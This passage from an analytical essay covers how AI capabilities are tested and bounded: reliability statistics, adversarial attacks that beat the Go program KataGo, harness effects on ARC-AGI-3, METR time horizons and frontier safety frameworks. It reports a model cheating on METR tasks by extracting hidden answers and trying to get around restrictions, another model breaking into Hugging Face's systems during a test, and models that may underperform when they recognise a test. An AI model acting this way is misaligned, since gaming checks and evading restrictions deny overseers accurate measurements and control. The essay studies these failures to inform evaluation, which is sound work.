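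Software has none of these advantages. It has far more states than the non-repeating parts of a computer, it has little repeated structure, and its functions aren't continuous. One changed digit can send a program down a different branch. Parnas thought better technology would never remove this difference. Programmers can divide a program into small modules or use logic to prove things about it, but he argued that the modules still interact in ways nobody foresees and that the proofs become too complicated to use.

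In his account, military software becomes reliable through ground tests, flight tests and repairs in the field, as in Vietnam, where programmers left debugging notes on the walls of trucks. He objected to the missile defence software because its first realistic test would be a nuclear war, with no time for repairs.

Language models fit this argument only in part. The arithmetic inside a model is continuous, so a tiny change in its internal numbers only slightly changes the probability of each possible next word. But nobody knows a useful limit on M, and the smallest change a user can make to a text is a character or a word. Adding the word "not" may reverse the correct answer. Models do have some continuity, since they usually handle spelling mistakes and rewording that would stop an ordinary program. Without a known limit, though, that continuity can't support the kind of guarantee that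 the engineer has.

### How many tests would be enough?

If testers can't interpolate, they could try to test every combination of the variables. Three variables at five levels each give 5³ = 125 combinations. Ten variables give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625, which would take more than 18 years to test at one a minute.

Testers need the full grid only if any combination could give a result that the other tests don't predict. If each variable has a separate effect and the effects add up, one baseline test and four more for each variable are enough. That makes 13 tests for three variables and 41 for ten. With ten variables, assuming that effects add up saves almost ten million tests, but the 41 tests can't show whether the assumption is true.

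A different approach is to draw test cases at random from ordinary use and estimate how often the system fails. If the chance of failure on each trial is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. The number of trials needed doesn't depend on the number of variables, which is a great advantage. But a service that answers a million requests a day could pass this test and still fail almost 1,000 times a day. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion trials would take three billion trials without a failure.

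Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software that people's lives depend on. A typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and they note that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

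They also examined a shortcut, in which testers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98 per cent after the first repair and 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But each bug is rarer than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

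These figures are for a system that handles ten inputs a second and can't be tested faster than real time. If the system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the same requirement would take only 1.3 years. Language models that give short answers are closer to this second case, because a company can run many copies at once. Testing takes much longer when each task lasts hours or a person has to judge each result.

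The 3/n rule also requires the test cases to have the same mix as the cases the system handles in use, so it doesn't apply when someone searches for inputs on which the system fails.

### Hidden weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

The board game Go offers unusually clear evidence of what such a search can find. Two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. The best programs are far stronger than any human. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program only to beat KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo on any position but could not see its internal numbers.

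The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. But a new attacker trained against the repaired version found an unrelated weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it.

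This ring attack won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at settings where it plays much better than the best humans. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring. More calculation helped somewhat, but KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

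Yet the attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. No single scale of ability can rank these players, so a general score would predict at least one of the matches wrongly.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90 per cent of games, without a computer's help. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

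KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attacker soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against a version from May 2023. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair on later versions and tried two other repairs. The table gives the number of positions the defending program examined per move, because examining more positions makes it harder to beat.

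| Repair | Original ring attack | Newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions | No wins | 91% of games at 512 positions against the December 2023 version, 56% at 65,536 against the May 2024 version |
| Nine rounds of training the attacker and the defender in turn | Very few wins | 81% at 512 positions, and 42% at 65,536 with a different attacker |
| A different kind of neural network | 2.5% at 512 positions | 78% at 65,536 positions |

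The attacker that won 91 per cent used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. Most of the others used variants of the ring attack, with a different shape of ring or different stones inside it. People find these differences minor and the variants about equally easy to defend against. The repaired programs were trained on many examples of the attack but still could not reliably interpolate between them.

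The repairs did make attacks take more computation. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the second repair won only 4 per cent when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes little computation, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

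Go programs are narrow systems and may be unusually vulnerable. But Go should favour the defender, since the rules allow few moves at each turn and the programs' average play is far beyond human ability. The results show that a system can perform extremely well on average and still fail in ways a beginner could avoid.

### A model of the gaps

Users often have only a benchmark average by which to judge an AI system. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) works out what they should conclude from it. He places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together, and gives each a number as its correct answer. The AI system has the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing straight lines between them, as the engineer did with the stall curve.

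The difference is that the correct answers follow Brownian motion, a random path with no jumps but so rough that it has no definite slope anywhere. There is no limit on M, and the engineer's error formula no longer applies. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is:

σ² = d(X − d) / X

In a gap of length X between two known points, the expected squared error is zero at the points, X/4 in the middle and X/6 on average. The typical error is the square root of this, so halving the gap reduces the error in the middle by only 29 per cent. For a smooth curve, halving the gap reduces the limit on the error by 75 per cent. The system is jagged because some gaps are longer than others.

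Gans illustrates the effect on users with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The spans average 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 80 per cent of the distance on the long ones, so the span under their feet averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the known points are scattered completely at random, the average gap that users meet is twice the plain average, and so is their expected squared error. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

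Someone who sees only average quality must accept or reject the system for every task at once. A walker who needs an average below 6 metres should refuse this bridge, although the reported average span would make it look safe. Someone who could see where the supports stand would use the short spans and avoid the long ones. In the model, a user who knows how reliable the system is on each task always gains something from it, even if relying on it blindly would do more harm than good.

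Gans represents a larger, better-trained system by adding known points. Doubling the number of known points on the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80 per cent of the distance on the longer ones. He suggests this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

That conclusion is about how uneven the gaps are relative to their average length, but gaps above any fixed length quickly become rare as points are added. If points are scattered randomly with an average gap of 1, about 9 per cent of tasks fall in gaps longer than 4. Doubling the number of points cuts that share to 0.3 per cent. The model therefore doesn't imply that larger systems will keep failing just as often.

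Gans's conclusions also depend on his assumptions. He chose Brownian motion because it makes the mathematics manageable, and says he doesn't mean it literally. He scatters the known points without regard to demand, but developers have good reason to train most on the tasks their customers bring. A benchmark with the same mix of tasks as users bring would already include the effect of long gaps, so the average misleads mainly when test questions lie closer to the training material than users' tasks do.

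### Predicting success from a task's demands

Researchers who want to predict performance on new tasks need more than one scale. ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") uses 18, including scales for attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

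Each scale has written criteria for rating how much of an ability a question demands, from 0 to "5+". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that the researchers used these criteria to rate 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. They recorded how often each of 15 language models succeeded at each level of demand. To predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, they compare the question's 18 ratings with the model's record.

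The ADeLe Team measures accuracy as Hardy and colleagues did, by how often a right answer had received a higher predicted probability of being correct than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. On new questions from familiar tasks, the method scored between 0.78 and 0.88, depending on the model. On tasks it had not seen, it scored between 0.73 and 0.85, about 0.03 lower on average. This is the best evidence in this section that some interpolation between tasks is possible.

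Because the researchers choose the scales in advance, an ability that all models have or all lack still gets an axis, which it wouldn't in factor analysis. The ADeLe Team goes further and argues that models with only one to three underlying abilities can't be jagged. The invented score matrix is a counterexample, because its three models are jagged and lie on a single line.

Ratings also show where existing tests lie on the map, which is often unclear from their names. The team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to test with those their questions demand. The best match was 40 per cent, and nine benchmarks scored 0. A tester who relied on the names could think two tests were far apart when they measured much the same thing.

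ADeLe can't guarantee its prediction for any particular question. Even at 0.85, it ranks a wrong answer as more likely to be correct than a right one in 15 per cent of pairs. Its question set also covers few of the possible combinations of demands. Eighteen scales with six levels each allow about 100 trillion combinations, or more than six billion for each question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* acknowledges that some combinations are infrequent in the set. Predictions for those depend on the pattern from more common combinations still holding.

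The method would fail on a task that makes only modest demands on all 18 scales but that a model gets wrong for some other reason. For example, amateurs can easily learn to defend against the ring attack in Go, so rating positions by how hard they are for people would wrongly suggest that KataGo was safe from it. All 15 models also predate the method's first publication in March 2025, and the team says much more powerful models and agents have appeared since.

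### Certificates for tests nobody has run

For a safety decision, a range that contains the true score with a known probability would be more useful than a best guess. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) derive such ranges in *Certifiable Evaluation* by assuming that the score matrix has low rank. Under this assumption, each model has a small number r of abilities, each task weights each ability, and the score is the weighted sum plus random noise.

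The paper proves that a benchmark with fewer than r tasks can't certify anything useful about an unseen task. For example, if a model has two abilities, a and b, and scores 100 on a test of a + b, then a could be 90 and b 10, or the reverse, so the score puts no useful limit on a task that needs only b. A second test could provide that limit.

The test has to be sufficiently different, though. Suppose that one test measures a, another measures a + 0.1b, and each score has a typical error of 2 points. The tester can find b by subtracting the first score from the second and multiplying by 10, but this also multiplies the noise, giving a typical error of about 28 points. A direct test of b would have a typical error of 2 points. Karuturi and colleagues therefore provide a procedure for choosing tests that differ usefully, which halved the width of the certified ranges compared with choosing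 tests at random.

The paper tests the theory on the scores of 157 models on 86 tasks. The effective rank was 8, so by the paper's theorem at least eight tests are needed. Ranges meant to contain the true score 95 per cent of the time did so at a rate within 0.8 percentage points of that target. This is a close match, and unlike ADeLe, the method gives a stated error rate.

The certificate depends on the assumption of low rank. An effective rank of 8 means eight dimensions describe the scores well, and the theory treats the rest as noise. If a new task depends on a ninth ability, the certified range may be far too narrow, and scores on the original tasks might not reveal this. The theorem also assumes that some quantities are known, presumably including how much the new task relies on each ability, but in practice testers would have to estimate them. A 95 per cent range also misses one time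 in twenty, with no limit on how far. That may be acceptable for deciding which tests to skip, but much less so if the misses include a dangerous skill.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

The 3/n rule needs huge samples because it counts only failures and successes. An engineer testing a wing learns much more from measuring the strain than from noting that the wing didn't break. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models.

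A model can answer the same request differently each time, so every request has some probability of producing a harmful answer. Testers can estimate that probability even when it is very small, for instance by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a sample rises in a regular way as the sample grows. If p is that highest probability and n the number of requests, −log p falls roughly as a power of n. These invented figures follow such a pattern:

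| Number of requests | Highest probability of a harmful answer to any one of them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no harmful answer and could conclude only that the failure rate was probably below 0.3 per cent. A tester who had measured each request's probability of producing a harmful answer could extend the trend and expect one at 100,000 requests. Jones and colleagues used this approach to forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemicals, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

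The forecast is statistical and assumes that the trend continues and that later requests come from the same mix as the sample. If one request in a million contains a phrase that reliably triggers a harmful answer, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not include it, and it may not be detectable from the measured probabilities. Testers would have to search for the phrase deliberately, as the Go researchers did when they trained their attackers.

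## Does a model's capability have an upper edge that testing can find?

Interpolation can at best predict what happens between tested points, but an envelope also needs an outer edge. An aircraft has one because its lift, strength and thrust are limited, and no pilot can safely exceed these limits through skill.

The weights of a finished language model, the numbers it learned in training, are also fixed. They limit what the model can do in one step, because it performs a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces. But it can write down intermediate results and use them in the next step, and the harness, the software around the model, can store notes, run programs and start again after a mistake. Many of the limits that testers find come from how these steps and tools are set up rather than from the weights.

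GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gives a rough idea of how much reasoning and tools lengthen the tasks a model can finish. Without written reasoning, it succeeds half the time on tasks that probably take people 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that with reasoning and tools the model can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Forty hours is 60 to 160 times as long, but the ratio is only a guide because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

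### Why a score is a lower bound

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes out what a benchmark score depends on. In simplified form:

score = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here θ is the model's ability, p is how testers prompt and run it, r is the computing they allow, j is the judge, and ε is chance. The function h is specific to one version of one benchmark.

Capability corresponds to the best p and r that anyone could find. Testers try only a few, so their best result is a lower bound on capability, provided that the model didn't cheat or get lucky. A model that fails with one set-up might succeed with another. To prove that an edge exists, testers would have to rule out every other set-up, including those nobody has invented.

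Aircraft have a mild version of this problem. Extending the flaps raises the wing's maximum lift coefficient and lowers the stall speed, so designers draw a separate diagram for flight with flaps down. But an aircraft has only a few flap settings, and its owner needs a regulator's approval to fit new flaps, while anyone with access to a model can write a new harness.

The work of getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation, and more attempts are the simplest form of it. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is:

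1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a 92 per cent chance in 50. The extra tries are useful only if someone can recognise the right answer, which is much easier when the task is writing a computer program than when it is writing a business plan.

Checking matters more on long tasks. If each step goes right 99 per cent of the time and a single error ruins the work, the chance of completing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to half after 69 steps. If a harness catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate drops to 0.1 per cent per step, and the same model's chance of finishing doesn't fall to half until 693 steps. This decline with length is probably the closest thing a model has to an aircraft's stall, but better checking can delay it until tasks are much longer.

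Further training changes the weights, so strictly speaking it produces a new model. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can do it, and it costs far less than training from scratch.

In 2023 Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to put such gains on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They looked at tools, prompting, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and training on newly generated data. For each technique, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than five times as much, and some to more than 20 times. Any extra training a technique required typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. These estimates came from published results for older models. Newer models already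 include some of the techniques, such as reasoning step by step, so the same additions would probably help them less.

### One model, two harnesses

The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal as well as reach it. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed.

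GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. This puzzled OpenAI's staff, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they found the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

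OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize made a similar comparison when GPT-6 Astra came out. It compared its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, with its Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

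| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, and the higher score cost less to achieve. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with no reasoning effort beat the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points.

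The harness caused the apparent ceiling in the Standard results, but a tester who had only those results could easily have mistaken it for the edge of the model's capability. From low effort upwards, the successive gains are 21, 16, 4.5 and 3.4 points, which suggests a ceiling somewhere in the 60s. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes such levelling off as typical when models get more time to reason.

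The table also shows that testing one variable at a time can mislead. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one point with the adapter, where scores were already close to 100 per cent. Measuring the effect of effort with one harness would therefore not have predicted its effect with the other.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites researchers who object that Astra's 99.9 per cent depends on a harness that rival developers can't use. This is a fair objection to comparing companies by that figure. TNW admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7. But anyone trying to bound what Astra can do needs the higher figure, because OpenAI recommends that its customers use the same two settings that were used to get it.

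A score of 99.9 per cent is almost the highest the test allows, so the model's capability may extend beyond what the test can measure. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own programs. For one game, the model wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting guards' movements. If a model can make new tools, testers can hardly list in advance every tool it might have.

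### Instruments that run out first

Measuring the length of tasks a model can complete avoids the fixed maximum of a percentage score. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take on a set of software tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of those times. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

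METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's cheating. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
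|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can make the horizon too short, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with programming it didn't do, although finding the flaw takes skill too. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the ones that would show where the edge lies. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

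The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Early in 2026, METR enlarged its task suite and changed its testing software. The models were the same, but GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent (METR, 2026). Across seven systems measured on both suites, Costa found that a doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one (95 per cent interval 2.0 to 2.6). Few independent measurements are available to check against, since 52 of the 71 main quantitative results in Costa's audit came from METR's programme.

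Equal steps along the time-horizon scale may not be equally hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in the essay on measuring AI progress, points out that even the claim that AI is "hitting the wall" needs a scale with equal steps. Epoch AI's general index has no maximum value, so it doesn't supply an upper edge either.

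METR's next set of measurements appeared in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The new suite has much longer tasks, and some that require judgement. According to Faisal, the length of task that leading models can complete is still doubling about every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on tasks whose answers no computer can check. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

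These failures look more like an edge, and so do some results from ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google on their own staff's AI use to calculate that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap is because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the task's field might finish up to ten times faster.

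Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of office work, but it is weaker evidence of a limit on capability. The company figures measure how reliably models work in the setups that staff use now, and on ARC-AGI-3 a different setup turned a mediocre score into an almost perfect one. Someone who can check the results and try again can also use a model that succeeds less than 80 per cent of the time.

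A model may also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test. METR judged such underperformance unlikely for GPT-5 in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). But OpenAI has since reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Bounding the conditions of use

Even without knowing the limit of a model's ability, an operator can still restrict where and how the model works. Makers of automated cars do something similar when they specify an operational design domain. SAE International, an engineering association, defines this term in its standard J3016 (2021) as the conditions a driving system is designed for, such as the type of road, the area, the time of day and the weather.

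UN Regulation No. 157 (2020), a simple example, originally let cars keep their lane automatically at up to 60 kilometres an hour, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Governments later raised the limit to 130. A car must also detect when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. Depending on the level of automation, it then alerts the driver to take over or brings itself to a stop.

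The maker of such a car doesn't have to find the worst road it could handle. Testers only have to show that it drives safely in the listed conditions and reacts properly at their edge. A comparable list for an AI agent, a model whose harness lets it take actions, might look like this:

| Automated car | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted roads | Files, accounts and websites it can reach |
| Maximum speed | Number of actions, or amount of computing, before a person checks |
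| Weather and light | Sources of text it may read |
| Driver ready to take over | Person who must approve certain actions |

Permissions can set a firm limit on some kinds of harm. Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds of up to £50 each and no more than 200 a day, and the payment system enforces both limits. The shop can lose at most £10,000 a day in refunds, even if it changes the harness or switches to a more capable model.

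Computing budgets are less dependable, because better software does more with the same budget. A $20,000 cap on spending for the ARC-AGI-3 test would have allowed none of the six runs with the Standard harness but four of the six with the adapter. Those four each scored at least 98.4 per cent.

Banning written reasoning would limit models much more tightly, but their ability without it is growing too. Researchers estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon without such reasoning at 15 to 40 minutes. Earlier, using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had made a median prediction that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

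Permissions also interact. An agent that can both read private email and send information out can leak the email, but an agent with only one of those permissions can't. Twenty on-or-off permissions allow more than a million combinations. Each operator needs to test only the combination it uses, but a company that sells the same agent to thousands of customers can't assume that they will all choose the same one.

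Some permissions have no natural measure of size. An agent that may only talk to customers can still give bad medical advice or persuade someone to hand over a password. Capping how many messages it sends doesn't limit what one message can lead a person to do.

Staying inside the domain doesn't guarantee safety even for cars. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. It was on a permitted road, and pulling over is often the safe response to a collision. An agent could likewise do damage by stopping halfway through a bank transfer or a software update.

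Operators can impose these limits only on models they control. Anyone who downloads a model's weights chooses its permissions, tools and budget, so a developer who publishes the weights can't enforce a domain afterwards.

An automated car doesn't look for a way off its permitted roads, but an agent pursuing a goal may treat a restriction as one more obstacle, and no list of conditions removes that difference. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in METR's tests when it exploited bugs to get at hidden answers, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to get around restrictions. The barriers around an agent are mostly software, and the best models are very good at finding flaws in software. Designers need an upper limit on that skill to know whether a barrier will hold, but tests provide only a lower limit.

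## Do dangerous abilities rise with general ability?

If testers can't find the upper limit of a model's skill at hacking or biology, they at least need a warning that the skill is becoming dangerous. A general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would be the easiest warning to get, because companies already run many of the tests behind it. But it would be dependable only if dangerous abilities rose in step with general ability, so that a model with a modest general score could not be dangerously good at anything. This is how the fourth condition for an envelope, that the hazards must depend on the variables on the chart, applies to abilities.

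AI companies can't wait for researchers to settle the question, because they have to decide what to test before each release.

### The dangers that companies track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists them as biological and chemical applications, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. Each kind has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical.

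In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cyber security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The three categories leave out some dangers that OpenAI doesn't yet know how to test well. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts these in a separate group, without thresholds. They include working alone for long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. The number of axes also differs between OpenAI's own documents. The company deals with persuasion under other policies, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal obligations, names four main risks: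 hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework follow a similar plan. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, describes the usual practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Developers decide in advance which capabilities would create an intolerable risk without safeguards, then test for them. The tests typically cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced hacking, and AI research without human help. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control.

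Companies make these lists by imagining how someone could cause a catastrophe and asking which ability would make it possible. This is a sensible start, but it can't show that the list is complete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. An aircraft maker with such a plan would test speed and load factor carefully but have no procedure for discovering roll coupling. The grades cover only written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than it has promised.

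OpenAI is now rewriting its framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two reasons: Astra was approaching the Critical level, and during a test, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by late November.

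### General ability as a gate

A company whose models are well behind the best may not want to pay for elaborate tests of every danger. For such companies, METR drafted a template, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. A company that adopts it treats a model as safe from catastrophic risk only while three things are true:

1. The model scores below a general capability threshold on every one of a set of ordinary tests, such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The company sets these limits below the best scores of early 2024.
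2. The model also scores below separate limits on cheap tests of biology, hacking and AI research skills.
3. Nobody has specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

If any of these stops being true, the company must begin full testing for dangerous capabilities. The template leaves the limits blank, but the published scores it includes for reference show that the choice of general test matters. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 20 per cent on BioLP-Bench, a test of understanding laboratory procedures, and the later o1 scored 33. The average expert scored 38.4, so o1 had closed 71 per cent of the gap between GPT-4o and an expert. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, the two models scored 39.0 and 42.6, so someone watching only that test would have seen little change.

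The general knowledge exam MMLU looks almost as insensitive, with a rise from 85.7 to 91.8 per cent, but mostly because both models scored near the top of the scale. In logits, the rise is 0.62 on MMLU, 0.68 on BioLP-Bench and only 0.15 on SimpleQA. METR partly guards against a badly chosen test by requiring the model to stay below the limit on every test.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of test that developers use, often starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. In a relative assessment, they compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model they have already judged safe. The Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, so that developers can draw conclusions about dangerous fields without testing them exhaustively. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name an obstacle that currently stops people from causing harm,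 such as a lack of laboratory skill, and developers test whether the model helps people overcome it. In a threat simulation, people attempt a safe version of most of the harmful process, with and without the model.

Each method relies on a different assumption about the number of axes:

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| General capability threshold or relative assessment | One axis is enough, because a weaker general-purpose model is also less dangerous |
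| Thresholds for each danger | There are a few axes, people can list them in advance, and each needs its own tests |
| Bottleneck assessment | Danger depends on the hardest remaining step, and experts know which step that is |
| Threat simulation | Nobody has to know the number of axes, but the simulation must resemble the real threat |

### Comparing safety benchmarks with a general score

Whether one variable is enough is partly a statistical question. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely dozens of safety measurements followed general ability. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

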